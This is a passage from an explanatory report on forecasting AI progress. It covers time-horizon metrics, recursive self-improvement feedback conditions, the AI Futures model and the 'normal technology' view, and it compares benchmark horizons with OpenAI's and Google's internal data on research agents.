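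Those are also the tasks that suit RL best. Ord points out in the discussion thread that RL mainly improves skills that have verifiable answers and that developers care enough to train, so benchmarks are now weaker evidence of other skills than they were before reasoning models. He also estimates that RL extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as learning to predict text. AI could hit a ceiling on work such as choosing a research question while its scores on checkable tasks continue to rise. METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, which is consistent with such a ceiling, but one result can't show whether AI has hit a ceiling or is starting from a low level.

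Steady improvement by language models on tasks without checkable answers, particularly tasks unlike anything in their training, would count against LeCun's view. So would an agent that learned an unfamiliar job over several months about as well as a new employee does. If results on such tasks instead stayed flat through another hundredfold increase in effective compute, that would be good evidence for a ceiling.

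Such tests work only if critics say in advance what they count as a language model. Current systems already combine text prediction with RL, tools and images. Without a definition, LeCun's supporters could count every addition that works as the different design he called for, and his opponents could count any system containing a language model as the old design, so no result would settle the dispute.

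### The same progress on two scales

Whether progress levels off can depend on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and measures how often each stretch is correct, a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can complete with acceptable reliability, so he measures task length, which has no upper limit.

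If errors are independent, a model with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability 0.5^(t/h). Each row's horizon in the table is four times the previous row's.

| 50% horizon | Success on 4-minute tasks | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 83% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 98.9% | 84% | 50% |
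| 16 hours | 99.7% | 96% | 84% |
| 64 hours | 99.9% | 98.9% | 96% |

The horizon's growth never slows, but success on one-hour tasks rises by 44 points, then 34, then 12, then 3. Someone who saw only that column would conclude that progress had stalled, while someone who saw only the four-hour column would see progress start slowly, surge, and then slow down.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* generalizes this by comparing leading developers, whose investment in compute grows exponentially, with developers on a fixed budget, who benefit only from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper bound. On an unbounded measure, the gap persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the extremely slow log(log C), where C is effective compute. Chess illustrates both cases. The best programs may keep improving against each other, but a cheap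 phone already beats every human player, so more compute would not raise its win rate against people.

A bounded score can often be converted into an unbounded one. If ε is now the failure rate on a whole task, log(1/ε) counts the "nines" of reliability, so going from 99% to 99.9% success adds as much as going from 90% to 99%. In the paper's derivation, log(1/ε) rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, even when the success rate has almost stopped rising. But under the usual scaling law for text prediction, halving the failure rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

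Changing the scale cannot remove a real ceiling, though. If horizons stopped at ten hours, success rates and nines of reliability would stop rising too. The ceiling in Ge and colleagues' logistic curve is therefore a claim about AI. But the inflection point they report is partly a consequence of the unit, because it appears only when the horizon is plotted in hours. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has no inflection point and slows down from the start.

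Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This supports the suspicion that some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve. But the leading models' horizons passed 30 minutes well before 2026, and then grew at least as fast through the harder range.

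The value of a longer horizon depends on the length of the job. A company that uses AI for one-hour jobs gains little when the horizon rises from 16 to 64 hours, because the failure rate falls only from about 4% to 1%. For a company that wants to hand over week-long projects, the same change raises the chance of success on a 40-hour task from 18% to 65%.

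## The view that AI research speeds itself up

Some forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate instead of levelling off, because AI systems now help with AI research. Better AI makes researchers more productive, their discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI from the same training compute. Davidson added this feedback to a compute forecast in 2023, but the mathematician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

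The usual name for this process is recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR (2026), two co-authors of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* point out that some people use the term for any feedback, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans. They prefer to ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, that is, whether AI would keep improving faster and faster even if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because new ideas would get harder for AIs to find too.

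### The condition for self-sustaining growth

The research equation from the compute model needs only one change. Replace experiment compute with total research effort R, which combines human researchers, AI systems and experiment compute:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

A is still algorithmic efficiency, and a larger β still means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Now hold the number of researchers and chips fixed, and suppose that a 1% gain in A produces AI good enough to raise R by s%. The numerator rises by λs% and the denominator by β%, so growth speeds up if

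(λ/β) × s > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the feedback loop. If λ/β is 1, progress speeds up on its own only if a 10% gain in efficiency raises research effort by more than 10%. If the gain raises effort by only 5%, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets more helpful, and progress slows unless someone adds researchers or chips. At a strength of exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate.

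Fixed experiment compute makes s smaller. If experiments and labour have equal weight in R, doubling all labour, human and AI, raises R by only about 41%. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives a simpler condition for software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of cumulative research input must more than double the output. This condition corresponds to s = 1, where AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

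In an explosion in the mathematical sense, capability heads to infinity by a certain date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this requires both a loop stronger than 1 and a generation time (the time one trip around the loop takes) that shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time doesn't shrink fast enough, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability stays finite. The generation time may be hard to shorten because developers have to train a new model before they benefit from most improvements.

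### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength, λ/β, from published data. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each grow about threefold a year. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the ratio of these two growth rates, so it is about 1, close to the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI.

They then split s into the effect of efficiency on capability and the effect of capability on research effort. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points, so one point requires roughly 15% more efficiency. With λ/β at 1, the loop sustains itself if an extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least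 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the gain, so the researchers made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%, and the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

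They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table also applies their formula to that range.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (METR survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3× |
| 2× (METR survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6× |
| 4× (Anthropic staff) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8× |

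The conclusion that the loop is too weak also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. With the newer estimate of tenfold a year, λ/β would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The Anthropic survey figure would then already put the loop above 1. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold a year recently, which would lower λ/β again. In METR's note, the two co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

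### Signs that the loop is strengthening

The 9% figure is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows that OpenAI considers the help worth the compute, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

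Faster coding speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A separate calculation by METR (2026) converts such increases into research output with the formula U = M^b, where M is the factor by which code increases, b is the share of time that researchers spend coding, and U is the factor by which their output increases. If code increases eightfold and researchers spend half their time coding, their output rises about 2.8-fold.

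This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose instead that every project needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, which takes half the time, while coding takes the other half. If coding became eight times as fast, each project would take 56% as long, so researchers would finish only 1.8 times as many projects.

### Why an acceleration could stall

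AI helps most with improvements that a program can check. Suppose training involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve limit it. They would expect a longer acceleration if AI then learned to improve those parts too.

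METR has tested this on a small scale by paying for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, and raises the concern that they take only the low-hanging fruit.

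AI research could also speed up while the abilities that matter most for the wider economy improve at the same pace as before. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, a task with clear scores, but not at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is further from sustaining itself, and estimated in September 2026 that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and that powerful models can train and improve smaller ones, but he sees no clear evidence yet that AI can improve itself without people. To do that, it would have to complete long chains of research tasks reliably, and OpenAI's models reach 80% success without help only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

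He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but he thinks even fully autonomous research would face diminishing returns, so each generation of AI would be harder to improve than the last. A runaway loop would need increasing returns, which he doubts are possible without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam's estimate is closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it looks. The productivity gains in METR's survey imply that the loop must become about 4 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. The much smaller figure of 1.8 times comes from Anthropic's survey, in which staff judged their own productivity.

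The short tasks at OpenAI are weaker evidence than the diminishing returns, because a model that needs frequent correction can still double a researcher's output. The feedback condition depends on that output, regardless of who supervises the work. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about its conclusion because the case rests on many assumptions. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be next.

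### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures model is the most detailed forecast built on research feedback. It starts with training compute, experiment compute and human labour, and adds the work of AI systems. Human and AI coders together determine how quickly a company can implement experiments. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gains from each one. The resulting discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency, with diminishing returns. Efficiency and training compute then determine how capable the next AI is, and that AI contributes to further research.

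The model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls.

Taste matters most in the last stage because a company with unlimited coders still has a limited number of chips for experiments. AI Futures Project therefore calculated whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating. With the median settings of December 2025, better taste alone was not enough, and each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations. The model can still reach superintelligence when the doublings slow down, because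 the supply of chips also keeps growing.

The same researchers had given research feedback more weight in an earlier model, made for *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. That model left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so doubling research speed doubled the growth of efficiency indefinitely. When they corrected this and lowered their estimates of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding, the forecast date for a superhuman coder was delayed by about two years. Adding experiment compute as an input delayed it by another year.

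### Three ways to date the automated coder

To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the modellers need to know how much effective compute it requires. They originally extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80%-success horizon he thought was required from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

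Later in 2026, AI Futures Project added two more anchors. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the modellers think it would have when it reaches the milestone. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other anchor, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the modellers extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the first half of 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the upper end of the range in a METR study that METR considers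 biased downwards, would add about a year.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin and comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The raw figures imply a doubling time of about two months. The modellers lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual capability trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

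In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The later update moved the forecasts slightly earlier, and in it a third modeller, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%. These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible and that governments do not intervene to slow them.

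All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the uncertain settings for each anchor and the anchors share the rest of the model. The modellers tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

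An automated coder would not necessarily make the loop self-sustaining. In the model, the ECI rises by 15 points a year, so if uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it doubles about every six points. At an uplift of 2, one more point makes coding about 6% faster. The gain per point approaches 12% as uplift becomes very large, so it never reaches the 15% threshold from Cunningham and colleagues, even if research consisted entirely of coding. A shorter doubling time or a higher return to research could make the loop self-sustaining. Otherwise, it would also require AI with better research taste.

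### A 2025 survey of forecasters

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot survey from August 2025. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records in general forecasting, about a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute normally grows 13.5-fold a year, three times that pace is 13.5³, or about 2,500-fold a year.

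The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that any acceleration would most likely come from better methods for improving models after their initial training.

The experts and superforecasters also gave probabilities assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Assuming instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

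METR treats these results as only suggestive, because the groups were small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also predates most of the recent evidence on coding agents. It is mainly useful for identifying month-long research projects as a test that could bring the two groups' views closer together.

### What happens if compute growth stays constant?

If AI speeds up AI research, capability growth can rise even when compute growth doesn't, which cannot happen in a compute model with a constant elasticity. This acceleration can begin well before the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining.

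Let g_H be the growth rate of the researchers and experiment compute that people supply, and g_C that of training compute. AI's contribution to research effort grows at s(g_A + g_C), because both better algorithms and larger training runs make AI more capable. In steady growth, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows at

g_A = (λ/β)(g_H + s × g_C) / (1 − (λ/β)s)

If human-supplied inputs grow threefold a year, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and λ/β is 1, the ECI rises by about 17 points a year without feedback. It eventually rises by 24 points a year at a loop strength of 0.28, and by 39 points a year at 0.56. A loop strength of about two-thirds would eventually triple the growth of effective compute, which is the acceleration that the forecasters considered in 2025.

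These are long-run rates, and AI contributed little to research until recently, so current data may not show them yet. The public ECI has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, but Anthropic's internal index has sped up. This fits METR's finding that Anthropic's own AI is already speeding up the company's research.

If capability grew faster while compute growth stayed constant, that would not prove that AI was speeding up its own research. The expansion of reinforcement learning could have the same effect, but only for a while. If AI is speeding up its own research, the effect should grow as AI improves and be strongest at companies whose AI does the most research.

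The two views agree if experiment compute is the bottleneck. Extra AI researchers would then wait for chips, s would fall towards zero, and algorithmic progress would depend on the growth of experiment compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. A company could get around this limit with better research taste, which lets it learn more from the same number of experiments, or by choosing research that needs fewer chips.

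A shortage of training compute could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until the company has more compute. But compute growth may be the only reason researchers have found methods that suit large training runs. If that growth stopped, they or their AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

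Feedback can also run through chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in software alone from loops in which AI also improves chip technology or chip production, and notes that these could drive an intelligence explosion even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. More capable AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips. In both cases compute would grow faster, so a compute model that took the higher growth as an input could still forecast capability correctly, but it would not explain why growth had risen. These loops are slower than software research because they need factories, power and data centres. They also need political consent, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

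## The view that adoption and real work set the pace

Some researchers think slow steps outside the laboratory determine when most of AI's effects arrive. They accept that benchmark scores are rising fast, but argue that organisations take years to change how they work, real tasks rarely come with complete instructions, and a system that usually succeeds still needs someone to catch its failures.

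The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean its effects will be small. They expect people to adopt AI gradually and to keep control over how they use it.

### From invention to use

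Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor classify most advances in generative AI to date as inventions.

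In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives each stage its own measure.

| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators |

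The ECI and METR's time horizons measure only invention. Anyone who forecasts economic effects from them skips three stages, all of which have speed limits. Narayanan's limits include the gap between capability and reliability, the time users need to learn a tool, safety, reorganisation, and changes in laws and norms. He compares this to the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor achieved little, and the big gains came decades later, when owners redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors.

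Slow deployment can also hold back capability. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life* explains that developers of self-driving cars need field trials to gather data for the next version. One fault appeared when Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. If other fields work the same way, AI improves in them once per deployment cycle, and a larger training run does little to shorten that cycle.

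Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect usable capability to lag well behind benchmarks, and AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Their view also implies that a slowdown in compute growth would have little effect on the economy for some years, because companies would still be adopting what AI can already do.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, extends the thesis to AI that improves itself. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so faster development doesn't bring them about immediately. It adds that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. The "should be" is a recommendation, and the forecast holds only if institutions follow it.

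OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's September account of AI in its own research, describes one such limit. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the restriction barely reduced the total number of chips allocated.

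*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can miss real-world usefulness and that adoption is slow, especially where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. Adoption can be slow on average but very fast in the places that matter most. AI companies are probably among those places, since their staff build the tools and can start using them the same day. The average OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose elevenfold between May and October 2026, to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

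### Bottleneck tasks

Economists have another explanation for slow effects, which applies even to organisations that adopt AI immediately. Suppose a job consists of tasks that are all necessary, and AI makes some of them s times as fast. If those tasks used to take a share a of the working time, the worker's output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Output if twice as fast | Output if ten times as fast | Output if instant |
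|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

If AI already does half of a job ten times as fast, making that half instant adds only 10% to output. Extending the tenfold speed-up from 50% to 80% of the job nearly doubles output. Breadth therefore matters more than peak ability, and the tasks that AI cannot do limit output. When AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast, the remaining fifth takes up 71% of the working time. In its September account, OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

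In the model, output rises slowly while AI spreads through the easy tasks, then very quickly as it takes over the last few tasks. A long period of modest economic effects therefore doesn't rule out a sudden rise later.

The formula also assumes that doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is below 1, the tasks left to people put a ceiling on output. If it equals 1, as in the formula METR uses to convert extra code into research output, there is no ceiling. A research team with enough chips might make up for mediocre choices of experiment by running many more, but a hospital cannot replace nursing with better paperwork. The elasticity therefore probably differs a lot between industries, which a single figure for the whole economy would hide.

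### How much reliability costs

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% success a low bar and notes the lack of data on time horizons at 95% or 99%. Few companies would accept software that fails half the time. If errors occur at a constant rate, a model that completes 50% of 40-hour tasks completes 80% of 13-hour tasks, 95% of three-hour tasks and 99% of 35-minute tasks.

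On the same assumption, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but is about six doublings behind. A company that needs 99% reliability would wait about 22 months longer than one that needs 50% at METR's recent pace, or three and a half years longer at the old seven-month pace. Either delay is long, but much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Reliability would hold AI back for longer if many failures were unrelated to the length of the task, for instance because the request was unclear. METR's tidy tasks contain few failures of that kind, so evidence about them has to come from real work.

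### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's September account covers tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded on each task whose actual outcome it could find. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

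Success rates generally rose, but a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* extends the record to October. Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work:

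| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Building a new AI model requires all of this work, so the low rates matter most in the bottleneck model.

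People also still supply most of the ideas. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Others told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that people have to check closely before using it at scale.

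Staff still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people in the research organisation, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. These choices are hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, but the results suggest that an agent can be very useful without being able to finish long tasks alone.

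Google published similar data in October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model. The report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that humans remain involved even where AI automates parts of the work. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that some Google employees doubted that Argon's benchmark results reflected its real abilities, citing in particular its uneven performance at programming.

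### Naam's comparison

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compares these internal results with the horizons that benchmarks imply. Naam estimated the task length at which each company's AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work. He calculated the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks from ECI scores, using the five-point rule of thumb.

| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | 80% horizon implied by benchmarks | Ratio |
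|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

The hours in the third column follow from Naam's ratios. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. Google's chart covers only one period, so it shows the size of the gap but not whether the gap is growing. Naam also calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

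Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. The evidence supports the claim about current ability well for unaided work at these two companies, but the two columns measure different things.

### Why real tasks give shorter horizons

METR needs tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of what researchers do. Like most benchmark makers, it also builds mainly tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within one or two years, and AI developers can then train for them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that few tasks in METR's earlier suite took people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and that most of those were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering. A developer could raise its models' time horizon by training them on similar problems.

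Even without such training, horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. A ratio of 33 or 41 between benchmark tasks and research at an AI company is therefore no larger than differences METR had already found. Task length doesn't always predict difficulty, either. In a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it, although pay should roughly track the hours an engineer needs.

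The two columns also count human time differently. An expert might be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a ten-hour task by METR's count could be a one-hour task by OpenAI's. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's ratios to about 3 and 4, or two doublings. Ten is the upper end of the estimated range, though, so part of the gap probably has other causes.

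Unclear requests are one of them. A METR task gives the agent everything it needs, while a researcher may leave out half of what they want and correct the agent later. In OpenAI's data, that correction means the agent did not succeed alone. Such failures shorten the 80% horizon a lot. Suppose that 10% of requests fail regardless of length. The agent then has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If its errors occur at a constant rate, this cuts the 80% horizon roughly in half. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

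Researchers also change which tasks they give agents as the agents improve. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a quarter to three quarters of all requests, the overall success rate stays at 50%. Grouping tasks by length doesn't fully solve this, because one two-hour task can be much harder than another. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would make progress look slower than it is. But researchers may also have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would have the opposite effect. In November OpenAI warned that part of the rise might come from changes in what researchers delegate.

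### A gap in level or in growth?

A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they will reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. In that case, the gap delays AI's effects without changing the trend. But if benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons double every seven months, the ratio grows past 300 within two years.

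Naam estimates that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR assumes that success rates fall along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length increases. If we make the same assumption and take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, each month's two success rates determine a curve.

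| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |

At 80% success, the length of real-work tasks that agents can complete has lagged far behind METR's pace, as Naam says. At 50% success, it has grown faster than METR's long-run trend, and at 35% it has nearly kept up with METR's recent trend. The agents improved a lot on long tasks but hardly at all on short ones.

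The 80% row is the least certain, because it extrapolates from tasks of at least two hours to tasks of a few minutes. Still, the March curve predicts 87% success on tasks of seven or eight minutes, close to the 86% that OpenAI reported for tasks under 15 minutes. A constant share of impossible requests would not explain the slow growth at 80%, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor each month. A growing share could explain it, for instance if researchers began phrasing short requests more casually. The agents may also have a persistent weakness that affects even short tasks, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

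The choice of trend makes a difference of nine years to when agents could do a full week of research work alone with 80% success. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon reaches 40 hours on these dates:

| Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | end of 2028 |
| 5 months | late 2029 |
| 7 months | around the start of 2031 |
| 19 months | 2038 |

Only the slowest of these trends resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual timetable, and it is based on seven months of data from one company. These dates also exclude the time other organisations would need to adopt such agents.

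### How the forecasters allow for the gap

AI Futures Project had warned that benchmark times and real-world times could differ significantly, as Naam acknowledges, and its later forecasts allow for this. Kokotajlo expects AI to replace a company's coders only once its 80% benchmark horizon reaches a year, or about 2,000 working hours. At the present gap, a factor of 33, that equals about 60 hours of real work. If the gap stays at that size, his forecast can still hold, provided that agents able to work alone for a week and a half are good enough to replace the coders. A growing gap would undermine any forecast based on benchmark horizons, which is one reason to prefer his group's newer method of extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers.

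That method measures the help people get from AI, which can grow even while unaided horizons stay short. METR found that Anthropic's progress is speeding up with AI's help, but Anthropic reports no cases of AI completing its research tasks autonomously. For a company that wants to hand over whole projects, however, the unaided horizon is the relevant measure.

METR has begun to test messier work but does not yet have a series that could show a trend. A fixed sample of real requests from researchers could provide one, if experts recorded how long each request took them and every new model was given the same requests. The mix of tasks would then stay constant, which is not possible with OpenAI's current data. If the 80% horizon on that sample doubled every few months, the gap between benchmarks and real work would be mainly in the length of the horizon, not its growth rate. If the horizon stayed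 near 15 minutes while benchmark horizons kept doubling, Naam would be right about the growth rate too.

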